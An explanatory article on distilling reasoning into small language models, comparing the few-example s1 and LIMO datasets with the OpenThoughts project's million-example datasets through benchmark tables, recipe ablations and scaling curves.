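# OpenThoughts: how much data it takes to distill reasoning into smaller models

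## Reasoning distillation, the few-example claims and the OpenThoughts project

OpenThoughts is an open research project that builds public datasets for teaching small language models to reason. It uses distillation, in which a strong model (the teacher) writes out solutions to many problems and a weaker model (the student) trains on them. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the practice as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. AI companies also distill their own models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) gives smaller, more efficient versions of a flagship model as an example of authorized use.

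Distillation of reasoning spread quickly in early 2025. A reasoning model writes out its step-by-step working, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer, and for a while most such models hid their traces. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) credits Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 with changing this by showing users their traces. Along with R1, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released smaller student models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples. Within weeks, two academic groups reported strong results from a thousand examples or fewer. The OpenThoughts team instead used more data, and its final dataset had 1.2 million examples.

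The number of examples needed affects how much it costs to copy a model's reasoning and how many of its outputs the copier has to collect. A thousand requests could go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. By comparison, Toner cites a report in which Anthropic counted over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts by three Chinese firms.

### How a student learns from a trace

A training example has three parts: a question, the teacher's reasoning trace and the teacher's final answer. The student is already a capable general model, so the training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training of an existing model to predict the responses in a set of examples. Call the question *x* and the tokens of the trace and answer together *y*₁ to *y*_T, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The loss for one example, the quantity that training tries to make small,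 is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *p*_θ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to the teacher's next token given the question and the teacher's preceding tokens. The sum covers only the response. Training software masks the question's tokens, so the student receives them as context but they add nothing to the loss.

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 6?" and the teacher's response is "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 102. Check: 102 ÷ 6 = 17. Answer: 102." Before training, the student gives probability 0.9 to "60", 0.8 to "42" and 0.9 to the first "102" (the numbers are invented). It gives only 0.05 to "Check", because it would normally stop after "102". Using natural logarithms, the losses on these four tokens are 0.11, 0.22, 0.11 and 3.00. "Check" accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total, so training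 pushes hardest to make that word more likely. If its probability rises to 0.6, its loss falls to 0.51. The student, which could already multiply, has then picked up a habit of checking its answers.

A trace that ends in a wrong answer contributes to the loss in the same way as a correct one, so checking answers is a separate, optional step in building the dataset. The formula requires only the teacher's text, not its parameters, so access through a public interface is enough to copy the teacher.

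### The benchmarks

Five tests recur in this literature.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each year's set has 30 problems, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.
- MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty in algebra, geometry, probability and similar topics.
- LiveCodeBench has programming tasks, which it sorts by release date. Guha and colleagues use 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, and 369 later ones that run to January 2025.
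- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People with PhDs in the relevant field score about 70%.
- JEEBench has 515 physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges.

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a gap of a few points in one year's results can be luck. Guha and colleagues average over repeated runs, which removes some of the noise from sampling the student model's answers but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

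### The case for a thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, which left 24,496. They drew most of their final 1,000 examples from these, spreading the draws over 50 subject areas and favoring long traces. Training their student model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

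The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with budget forcing, a technique that appends the word "Wait" when the student would end its trace, so that it continues reasoning. Those extra 6.7 points come from more computation at test time, so they aren't evidence about the effect of data. Even without them, the student beat OpenAI's o1-preview (44.6%) on this exam, though it stayed well behind on GPQA Diamond.

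Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples in *LIMO* and selected them more strictly. From tens of millions of mathematics problems, they kept 2,125 that a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. Three teacher models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote solutions. A simple formula scored each solution by its length and how often it used words like "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore". The 800 highest-scoring solutions became the dataset (the first version, from February 2025, had 817). The student model was again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained for 15 passes over the data.

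| 32B model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untrained | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's own distilled student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untrained | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 | Ye and colleagues |
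| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 | Ye and colleagues |
| Student of OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 | Ye and colleagues |

The same untrained model scores ten points higher on AIME 2024 in one paper than in the other. The two groups sampled answers differently, so comparing s1 with LIMO across the table is risky.

Both groups give much the same explanation, which is that a modern base model is trained on so much mathematics in pretraining that it already has most of what it needs. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that fine-tuning "just activates" an existing ability to reason. Ye and colleagues call their examples "cognitive templates" and say explicitly that a few good ones suffice only if the model's prior knowledge is rich enough. When they tested this condition, the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture but poorer training data, reached only 9.2%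 on AIME 2024 after training on the LIMO set. Size also mattered, with a 3-billion-parameter student scoring 2.5% and a 72-billion-parameter student scoring 68.3%. The claim therefore applies to large models with rich prior knowledge, and gives much less reason to expect similar results from the 7-billion-parameter models that OpenThoughts mostly trains.

Whether the traces were correct seems to have mattered surprisingly little. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the s1 answers correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student model to imitate the reasoning process.

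Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether more data would help by training the same student on their full pool of 59,000 examples. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% with the selected thousand, and the scores differed by half a point or less on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. Training took 394 GPU hours on the full pool and 7 on the small set. The accuracy comparison is too imprecise to settle much. The 95% interval for the AIME difference runs from 13 points worse with the full pool to 20 points better, so the result is consistent with a large gain from more data. The results do support careful selection, since a random thousand from the same pool reached only 36.7% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match the 800,000 used to train DeepSeek's student.

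Ye and colleagues also tested dataset size, and their results look less like a plateau than their summary suggests. They ranked their pool by quality score and trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 examples. The first 400 raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.5%, which is most of the gain, but 800 examples gave 63.3% and 2,000 gave 69.6%. Accuracy rose even though the added examples ranked lower on the team's own quality measure. On MATH500 it rose only from 94.8% to 95.8%, but there was little room to improve.

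Ye and colleagues' comparison with OpenThoughts-114K, an early dataset from the project, is the most direct challenge to scaling up the data. With the same base model, training on 800 examples beat training on 114,000 on all ten benchmarks, with an average score of 78.1% against 58.3%. They tentatively attribute this to unfocused problem selection in the larger set. The true gap may be smaller, though. Guha and colleagues trained a student with only 7 billion parameters on OpenThoughts-114K and measured 84.4% on MATH500 and about 44% on GPQA Diamond. Both scores are higher than those Ye and colleagues report for a student trained on the same dataset and more than four times as large. Something in the training or grading probably lowered the larger student's scores.

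These results are from early 2025, and Muennighoff and colleagues soon updated theirs by replacing the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats the new version, s1.1, as the reference model of the family. The two sides of this disagreement overlap a good deal, since Ryan Marten, a lead author of the OpenThoughts paper, generated the new traces, and Muennighoff co-authored that paper.

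### The project and its releases

The Open Thoughts team describes the project as a community effort to curate open datasets for post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful one. Its members come from Bespoke Labs, Stanford, Berkeley, the University of Washington, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Toyota Research Institute and several other institutions. They publish their datasets, their code and the OpenThinker models they train on the data. In their newer work, OpenThoughts-Agent, they build datasets for training AI agents. The machine-learning conference ICLR chose the reasoning paper, under the title *OpenThoughts*, for an oral presentation in 2026.

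The first dataset in the line, Bespoke-Stratos-17K, reused the question sources of an earlier open project, Sky-T1. It used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and GPT-4o-mini to filter out incorrect solutions. OpenThoughts-114K kept the same teacher but drew many more questions from the same kind of source: 89,000 in mathematics, 20,000 in code, 4,000 in science and 1,000 puzzles. The team checked mathematics answers against known solutions and ran code against unit tests, then discarded traces that failed. They did not verify the science answers.

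For OpenThoughts2-1M, the team tried 26 question sources and sampled from the best. The dataset includes 600,000 verified examples from OpenR1-Math, another open dataset, and 200,000 unverified examples from broader mathematics and code sources. OpenThinker2-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset, was the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size on standard benchmarks. OpenThoughts3-1.2M followed in June 2025, with 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The team based its design on more than 1,000 controlled experiments.

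Guha and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter student models improved steadily on AIME 2025, a test they did not use in the experiments that shaped the last recipe.

| Dataset | 7B student | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-17K | Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 12.7 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | OpenThinker-7B | 25.3 |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | OpenThinker2-7B | 38.7 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | OpenThinker3-7B | 53.3 |

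On the same exam, the repository for GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* lists a score of 44.6% for the original version, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 817 examples. OpenThinker3-7B scored higher with less than a quarter of the parameters but well over a thousand times as much data.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the question sources and the checking of answers also changed from release to release. For OpenThoughts3, the team also replaced DeepSeek-R1 with a different teacher, QwQ-32B. The score rose by 14.6 points in that last step while the dataset grew by only about a fifth, so most of the gain almost certainly came from something other than size.

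## How the OpenThoughts3 dataset was built and what each choice was worth

Guha and colleagues broke the design of a dataset into six decisions: where to get questions, how many sources to mix, which questions to keep, how many answers to collect for each, which answers to discard and which teacher model to use. They made these decisions in that order, separately for mathematics, code and science. For each option they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the resulting model's scores on eight benchmarks (three in mathematics, three in code, two in science). The option with the best average usually went into the recipe, and the next round of experiments built on it. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher until the last round.

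The size is the midpoint between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, large enough to show differences and small enough to afford. The answers for one dataset of this size cost about $300. To keep test questions out of the training data, the team removed any question that closely resembled a benchmark question or shared a run of 13 tokens with one. In a trial, this procedure caught all but 12 of 3,092 planted test questions.

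The table shows what each choice added to the eight-benchmark average, in points, calculated from the full results.

| Choice | Compared with | Math data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best question source | Median source | +4.7 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| Best one or two sources | Up to 16 sources | +3.8 | +4.9 | +2.9 |
| Best question filter | Random questions | +6.7 | +3.3 | +2.1 |
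| 16 answers per question | One answer per question | −1.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Best answer filter (not adopted) | Random answers | −0.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| QwQ-32B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1 | +2.6 | +1.9 | +3.2 |

Differences of one or two points deserve little weight. The published standard errors are mostly 0.3 to 0.6 points, but they come from testing the same trained model several times, so they leave out the variation from generating the data and training again. Some recipes appear in more than one experiment, which gives a rough idea of that variation. For example, random questions from the winning mathematics source, with one R1 answer each, scored 38.1 in the comparison of sources, 37.6 in the comparison of mixtures and 35.2 as the baseline for question filters. Unless these runs differed in a way the paper doesn't describe, repeating a recipe can change its average score by almost three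 points.

### Choosing the questions

The team compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. Some sources were forum posts or contest problems, and others were questions that a language model had written or extracted from textbooks. Among the code sources, the student's average score ranged from 21.6 after training on a set of questions about database queries to 38.8 after training on puzzles from Code Golf, a forum where people compete to write the shortest program. The student averaged about 31 on the same tests before training, so the worst sources made it weaker.

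Human-written questions had no consistent advantage over model-written ones. In mathematics, the model-written OpenMath-2-Math scored 38.1 and the human-written NuminaMath scored 37.4. OpenMath-2-Math may have benefited from the choice of tests, because its questions derive from the training portion of MATH, and MATH500 comes from the same collection.

To find out whether variety helps, the team ranked the sources and drew equal numbers of questions from the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. For code, training on questions from two sources gave a score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for sixteen. Science scores also fell, but by less. Mathematics scores were more erratic. One source did best, at 37.6, but eight sources (35.8) did better than two (34.3). Guha and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sources matters more than their diversity. That is a reasonable basis for choosing sources, but the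 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because every added source ranked below the ones already in the mixture, so variety and quality changed together.

The chosen sources still held far more questions than the team had the budget to answer, so it compared ways of picking the best. Two methods that use a language model worked best. For code, GPT-4o-mini rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 10 against a description of programming-contest levels, and the team kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, GPT-4.1-mini answered every question, and the team kept those with the longest answers. The team also tested two older methods, fastText, a small text classifier trained to tell good questions from bad ones, and embeddings, which turn each question into a list of numbers so that software can measure its similarity to known good questions.

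In mathematics, selecting questions by answer length gave an average score of 41.9, against 35.2 for random selection, a gain too large to put down to noise. The best fastText filter averaged 35.6 and embeddings averaged 35.4. On the three mathematics tests alone, selecting by answer length raised the score from 56.6 to 66.0. In science, it raised the average from 33.8 to 35.9, slightly above the best fastText filter's 35.1.

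For code, using hard questions instead of random ones raised the overall average from 39.7 to 43.0, but the whole gain came from the mathematics and science tests. The score on the code tests fell slightly, from 28.6 to 27.7.

Selecting questions by difficulty rating also didn't help in the other two subjects, where it scored within 0.3 points of random selection. The ratings do track real difficulty, since R1 solved over 75% of the mathematics questions that GPT-4o-mini rated easiest and under 57% of those it rated hardest. Answer length seems to capture some other useful property, which the experiments don't identify. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini in writing the mathematics answers used for length selection, the student's average fell to 6.8. Guha and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a broken run seems more likely than a real effect.

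### Sixteen answers to the same question

A reasoning model writes a different trace each time it gets the same question, so a team can enlarge a dataset without finding new questions. Guha and colleagues compared 1, 4 and 16 answers per question, along with different rules for removing duplicate questions. They kept the total at 31,600 examples, so 16 answers per question left room for only 1,975 questions.

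Replacing 94% of the questions with more answers to the remaining ones made little difference. Under the team's later duplicate rules, going from one answer per question to 16 changed the average score from 39.8 to 41.3 for code, from 35.0 to 36.2 for science and from 41.7 to 40.1 for mathematics. All three changes are small enough to be noise. (The paper's main text ranks four answers first for mathematics, but its full results show one answer first, at 41.7, and four answers at 39.2.) The team chose 16 answers for every subject because this produced 16 times as many examples from each source.

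At this scale, training on about 2,000 well-chosen questions worked roughly as well as training on 31,600. OpenThoughts is closer in size to the few-example datasets when measured by questions than by examples.

### Discarding bad answers

To test whether a student model learns more from correct solutions, the team generated 63,200 answers for each subject, applied a filter and trained on 31,600 of the answers that remained. Some filters selected for correctness, either by using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether an answer was right or by keeping the answers that agreed with the majority. Others selected for length, language or style.

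| Answers used for training | Examples | Math data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Best filter | 31,600 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| Agreement with the majority | 31,600 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini accepts the answer | 31,600 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering because no filter clearly beat keeping every answer. But the unfiltered dataset was twice as large, so it is fairer to compare each filter with a random half of the data. By that comparison, the best filter for each subject gained 2.5 points in code and 1.0 in science, and lost 0.5 in mathematics. The best code filter was a fastText classifier that favored answers resembling R1's over answers resembling GPT-4o-mini's, which tests style more than correctness. The two correctness filters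 beat the random half in code but fell below it in mathematics and science.

Keeping all the answers still looks like a sound practical decision, because a team that has already generated 63,200 of them gains nothing by throwing half away. The results are weaker evidence that correctness doesn't matter, because GPT-4o-mini is poor at judging long solutions to hard problems, and a filter that makes many mistakes removes good examples along with bad ones.

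Another experiment avoids the problem of unequal size by training on two sets of 16,000 code examples. In one set, the Python answers had passed tests written by GPT-4o-mini, and the other was drawn at random. The model trained on the random set scored slightly higher on all three code benchmarks, for example 38.5 against 36.0 on LiveCodeBench. Here too, the quality of GPT-4o-mini's tests limits what we can conclude from the result.

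In the older OpenThoughts-114K dataset, the team had checked mathematics and code answers, and the effect of checking differed between the two student sizes tested. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 41.9 after training on the checked version and 45.0 on the unchecked one, while a 32-billion-parameter student averaged 64.5 on the checked version and 62.1 on the unchecked one. Guha and colleagues don't state the size of the unchecked version, but checking removes traces, so it was presumably larger. The extra data could explain why the small student scored higher on the unchecked version, but not why the large student scored lower on it. Perhaps wrong solutions do more harm to a student that can follow them, but this is a guess based on one pair of models at each size.

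### Did a weaker teacher teach better?

In the last round, the team replaced R1 with two other teachers, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The table shows each teacher's average on 12 benchmarks and its students' averages on eight benchmarks.

| Teacher | Teacher's own average | Student, code data | Student, math data | Student, science data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.3 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 35.9 |
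| QwQ-32B | 64.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 39.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45.2 | 29.0 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher in every subject. The appendix gives lower figures for R1's students in code (38.0) and mathematics (40.6), which would widen QwQ-32B's lead over R1. Guha and colleagues describe QwQ-32B as the weaker model and conclude that a better model isn't necessarily a better teacher.

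That description rests on a gap of 1.1 points, which comes from JEEBench, where R1 scores 92.3 and QwQ-32B scores 69.9. Without JEEBench, QwQ-32B has the higher average, 63.7 to 62.9. It also outscores R1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and both LiveCodeBench sets. As one would expect, the students did better in the subjects their teacher was better at. QwQ-32B's student had its largest advantage on the mathematics tests after training on mathematics data, scoring 71.6 against 64.8. After training on science data, R1's student did slightly better on the science tests (49.0 against 48.0), but QwQ-32B's student scored higher overall because it was better at mathematics.

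Phi-4-reasoning-plus is better evidence for the general lesson. Its average is low because, on code questions, it often leaves out the tags that the testing software uses to find a program, so the software marks the answer wrong. It is strong in mathematics, scoring 68.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 62.7 for QwQ-32B and 60.0 for R1. Yet the student that learned mathematics from it averaged only 49.0 on the mathematics tests, barely above the untrained student's 46. Its traces were hard to learn from, and the paper doesn't establish why.

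The team also had different teachers answer the 1,000 questions in the s1 dataset. The student trained on R1's traces scored 95.4% on MATH500 and 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 93.0% and 59.6% for the original Gemini traces and 87.0% and 51.5% for traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. On AIME 2024, the R1 and Gemini students both scored 56.7% and the Claude student scored 40.0%. The Gemini student's AIME score matches the one Muennighoff and colleagues obtained with budget forcing, so the Claude student may not have had the same help at test time. Claude 3.7 itself scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 with its largest thinking budget, compared with 76.0% for R1, so in this comparison the teacher that was better at math also produced the better student.

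A student can also outscore its teacher. In classifying US Supreme Court opinions as liberal or conservative, R1 was right 73.9% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 81.9% after training on R1's answers, which were filtered by majority vote without expert labels. This is less surprising than it would be for general reasoning, because the student had specialized in one narrow task.

### Long traces

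Long traces take a lot of compute to generate and train on, so the team tested whether shorter ones would work as well. It started with 12,000 examples from the finished dataset, whose traces averaged about 11,600 tokens. The student trained on them averaged 51.4 over four benchmarks. Dropping every trace longer than 8,192 tokens lowered this to 42.3, and dropping those longer than 2,048 tokens lowered it to 34.2. The untrained student averages about 37 on these tests, so training on only the shortest traces lowered its score.

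Some of the loss must come from having fewer examples, and probably easier ones, since a teacher tends to write short traces for easy questions. In another version, the team kept the examples but removed "self-reflection", which they identified by phrases such as "wait" and "but wait". The score fell to 26.3, but the edit also cut the average trace from 11,600 tokens to 328, removing nearly all of the working. Guha and colleagues conclude that self-reflection is essential, but the experiment can't separate the effect of reflection from that of length.

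Length matters less among answers to the same question. In the answer-filtering experiment for mathematics, training on the shorter half of each question's 16 answers gave a score of 41.1, close to the 41.6 for a random half. The student model apparently needs questions that require long solutions, but not the longest solution to each question.

### The finished dataset

The final recipe draws mathematics questions from OpenMath-2-Math, code questions from Code Golf and OpenCodeReasoning, and science questions from a physics forum and organic chemistry textbooks. A diagram in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the version of the paper that ICLR's reviewers read, shows how many questions remained after each step. The team started with 2.9 million mathematics questions, filtered them by answer length to get 180,000, removed exact duplicates to get 80,000, and randomly selected 53,000 of those.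 QwQ-32B then answered every question 16 times.

| Subject | Examples | Questions (examples ÷ 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 850,000 | 53,125 |
| Code | 250,000 | 15,625 |
| Science | 100,000 | 6,250 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 75,000 |

A dataset of 1.2 million examples therefore contains about 75,000 questions, fewer than the 114,000 examples in the project's first large release. The number of distinct problems is probably even lower, because the team did not remove duplicates from the code questions. OpenCodeReasoning lists 459,000 questions that cover only 28,319 unique problems.

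Generating the answers took 22,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and one training run of OpenThinker3-7B took 25,000 hours on older A100 chips. This was too much computing for the team to repeat its comparisons at full size.

### The risks of choosing one step at a time

Making the decisions one at a time keeps the number of experiments manageable, but it can miss combinations that work well together. The team chose its sources and question filters using R1's traces, then switched the teacher to QwQ-32B at the end. A source that worked well with R1 may not be the best one for QwQ-32B. The team also didn't test the proportions of mathematics, code and science, which it carried over from OpenThoughts2-1M.

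Ranking every option by its average over all three subjects creates a more specific problem. It rewards a code dataset for improving science scores, but Guha and colleagues found that such gains can vanish once the subjects are combined. They took two code datasets whose students scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA Diamond and mixed each with the same science dataset. Students trained on either mixture scored 52.7, because the science data already provided the first code dataset's benefit.

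The finding casts doubt on the difficulty filter for code, which scored best only because of gains outside code. Those gains may add little in the finished dataset, which has its own mathematics and science examples, and random code questions might have worked as well or better. Both mixtures also scored only about 20 on LiveCodeBench, where the code datasets alone had scored about 45. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but mixing subjects doesn't always lower code scores this much, since OpenThinker3-7B reached 64.5 on the same test after training on all three.

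All of the main comparisons used one student model and one dataset size, 31,600 examples. The result for answer checking reversed at 32 billion parameters, which suggests that a different recipe might work better for a larger student. The best choices at this dataset size also may not be the best at a million examples.

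## How performance rises from a few hundred to 1.2 million examples

The team chose its recipe at 31,600 examples and then built a dataset 38 times as large, so it needed evidence that the recipe would keep working as the data grew. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* has three sets of scaling curves, which plot benchmark scores against the number of training examples. The number of examples is shown on a logarithmic scale and roughly triples from each point to the next.

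The curves plot measured scores. A scaling law is a formula, often a power law, that researchers fit to measured scores to predict results at dataset sizes they haven't tried. Guha and colleagues describe a "strong positive correlation" between dataset size and performance, but they don't fit a formula, so the paper offers no numerical forecast beyond 1.2 million examples.

### What the curves compare

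In one set of experiments, the team took the winning option at each step of the recipe and trained students on samples of 316 to 31,600 examples. Later versions generally scored higher at every size, and the largest improvements came from choosing sources, filtering questions and changing the teacher. The trend is less clear in science, where the final recipe wasn't the best one. These results give some support to testing recipes at a single size, but they don't show whether the ranking of recipes holds above 31,600 examples.

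Another set of curves shows mathematics, code and science separately and extends to larger sizes, up to 250,000 examples in mathematics and 100,000 in science, with scores still rising. The baseline in these curves, called "No Pipeline", pools unfiltered questions from every candidate source and uses R1 as the teacher. OpenThoughts3 data beat it, but the two differ in sources, filtering, teacher and number of answers per question, so the gap measures the combined effect of these differences.

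The remaining curves use the full mixture, up to about a million examples. The team also trained the same student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four other datasets: two large ones, AM and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano data, and two small ones, s1.1 and LIMO. The table compares the large datasets.

| Test | Untrained | AM, 1.4M | Nemotron Nano, 1M | OpenThoughts3, 100K | OpenThoughts3, 1.2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
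| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 41.3 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 48.3 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | 36.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

In mathematics, 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples improved the student about as much as a million from Nemotron Nano, and on AIME they improved it far more than 1.4 million from AM. In code, they helped much less than either dataset. The number of examples is therefore a poor predictor of performance across different datasets. At full size, OpenThoughts3 leads on every test in the table, though its lead over Nemotron Nano on GPQA Diamond is less than one point, or about two questions.

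### How much a tenfold increase adds

On a logarithmic axis, a natural measure of progress is the gain for each tenfold increase in data. If a student scores *s*₁ after *n*₁ examples and *s*₂ after *n*₂ examples, then

$$\text{gain per tenfold increase} = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\log_{10}(n_2/n_1)}$$

In the paper's tables, the AIME 2024 score rises from 34.0 at 12,000 examples to 54.3 at 100,000 and 69.0 at 1.2 million. That works out to about 22 points per tenfold increase in data between 12,000 and 100,000 examples, and about 14 points per tenfold increase from there to 1.2 million.

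| Test | 12K | 100K | 1.2M | Gain per tenfold, 12K to 100K | Gain per tenfold, 100K to 1.2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 22 | 14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | 40.7 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 3.3 | 19 |

These scores come from separate experiments (a study of trace length, a comparison of student models and the final training run), so the calculation is only a rough guide. It suggests that returns are diminishing in mathematics and science, although the drop in the AIME gain, from 22 points to 14, equals between two and three problems out of 30.

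Code shows the opposite pattern, and its final score looks too high to be explained by data alone. A separate graph gives LiveCodeBench scores for the full mixture at eight sizes. Its scores of 40.0 at 10,000 examples and 43.5 at 100,000 are close to those in the table for 12,000 and 100,000. But the graph shows only 55.4 at a million, while the finished model scores 64.5. A fifth more data shouldn't add nine points when the previous tenfold increase added twelve. Something else probably differed in the final run, and if so, the last gain on AIME may also overstate the effect of data.

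### Where the rise stops or breaks

Scores on MATH500 and AMC23 level off as the data grows. On MATH500, the finished student scores 90.0 and its teacher, QwQ-32B, scores 90.6. On AMC23, an easier high-school contest with 40 problems, the student scores 93.5. More data doesn't raise scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by subject experts. On its multiple-choice questions, the untrained student scores 12.7, the finished one 10.2 and the teacher 10.3, so the student had little to gain by imitating this teacher.

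As the dataset grows, the code score on LiveCodeBench falls before it rises. The table gives the scores and the training settings, which the team changed as the dataset grew. An epoch is one pass over the data, and the batch size is the number of examples the student processes before each update to its parameters. The number of updates is therefore examples × epochs ÷ batch size. For 1,000 examples, with 7 epochs and a batch size of 96, that is about 73 updates.

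| Examples (approx.) | LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | Epochs | Batch size | Learning rate | Updates (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 | 19.7 | 13 | 32 | 0.00001 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 7 | 96 | 0.00002 | 73 |
| 3,160 | 32.6 | 7 | 96 | 0.00002 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 | 5 | 128 | 0.00004 | 390 |
| 31,600 | 46.1 | 5 | 128 | 0.00004 | 1,230 |
| 100,000 | 43.5 | 5 | 512 | 0.00008 | 980 |
| 316,000 | 48.0 | 5 | 512 | 0.00008 | 3,100 |
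| 1,000,000 | 55.4 | 5 | 512 | 0.00008 | 9,800 |

The untrained student scores 36.2 on this test, so training on 3,160 examples or fewer made it worse at programming. Only about a fifth of the mixture is code, so a set of 1,000 examples has around 200 code examples. Perhaps a student with so little training has learned to write long traces but not to finish them with a working program.

The LiveCodeBench score dips again at 100,000 examples, and the team saw a similar drop on its other code tests. Accuracy on medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems kept rising, and the whole loss came from easy ones. Retraining and retesting on the same data didn't fully explain the dips and jumps in the curves.

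The training settings may be part of the explanation. Between 31,600 and 100,000 examples, the team quadrupled the batch size and doubled the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. It also began packing, which joins several short examples into one sequence to save computing time. Because of the larger batches, training on 100,000 examples took fewer updates than training on 31,600, about 980 compared with 1,230, and packing would reduce the 980 further. But a change of settings ought to affect hard problems as well as easy ones, so it can't be the full explanation.

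### What the curves measure

The team searched for suitable training settings at each scale, because a batch size of 512 would give a dataset of 1,000 examples only about ten updates. The curves are best read as showing what a student can achieve with settings tuned to the amount of data. The student also gets about 130 times as many updates at a million examples as at a thousand, so the curves don't isolate the effect of the data itself.

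As the dataset grows, more of the added examples are new answers to questions it already contains. If the subsets are random samples of the 1.2 million examples (75,000 questions with 16 answers each), a subset of 10,000 examples covers about 9,400 different questions, and one of 100,000 covers about 56,000, three quarters of the total. By 316,000 examples, nearly every question is included, so the last part of each curve mostly shows the effect of adding more answers to the same questions.

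One year's AIME has too few questions to settle much, so the evidence that more data helps comes from gains on many tests at once, including some that weren't used to choose the recipe. One of those is HMMT, another high-school mathematics contest, where the student model's score rose from 2.0 before training to 42.7 after training on all 1.2 million examples.

### Which few-example claims survive

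The small datasets s1.1 and LIMO appear on the same graphs as single points near 1,000 examples. Guha and colleagues report that OpenThoughts3 beats both at the same size, with the same 7-billion-parameter student. Only the mathematics tests make a fair comparison with LIMO, because its roughly 800 examples are all mathematics problems. LIMO's creators also trained for 15 epochs, more than the OpenThoughts team used at any size.

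A thousand good examples were not enough to give this student nearly all the benefit of distillation. Its AIME 2024 score doubled between 12,000 and 1.2 million examples, and after training on a thousand it was still worse at coding than before.

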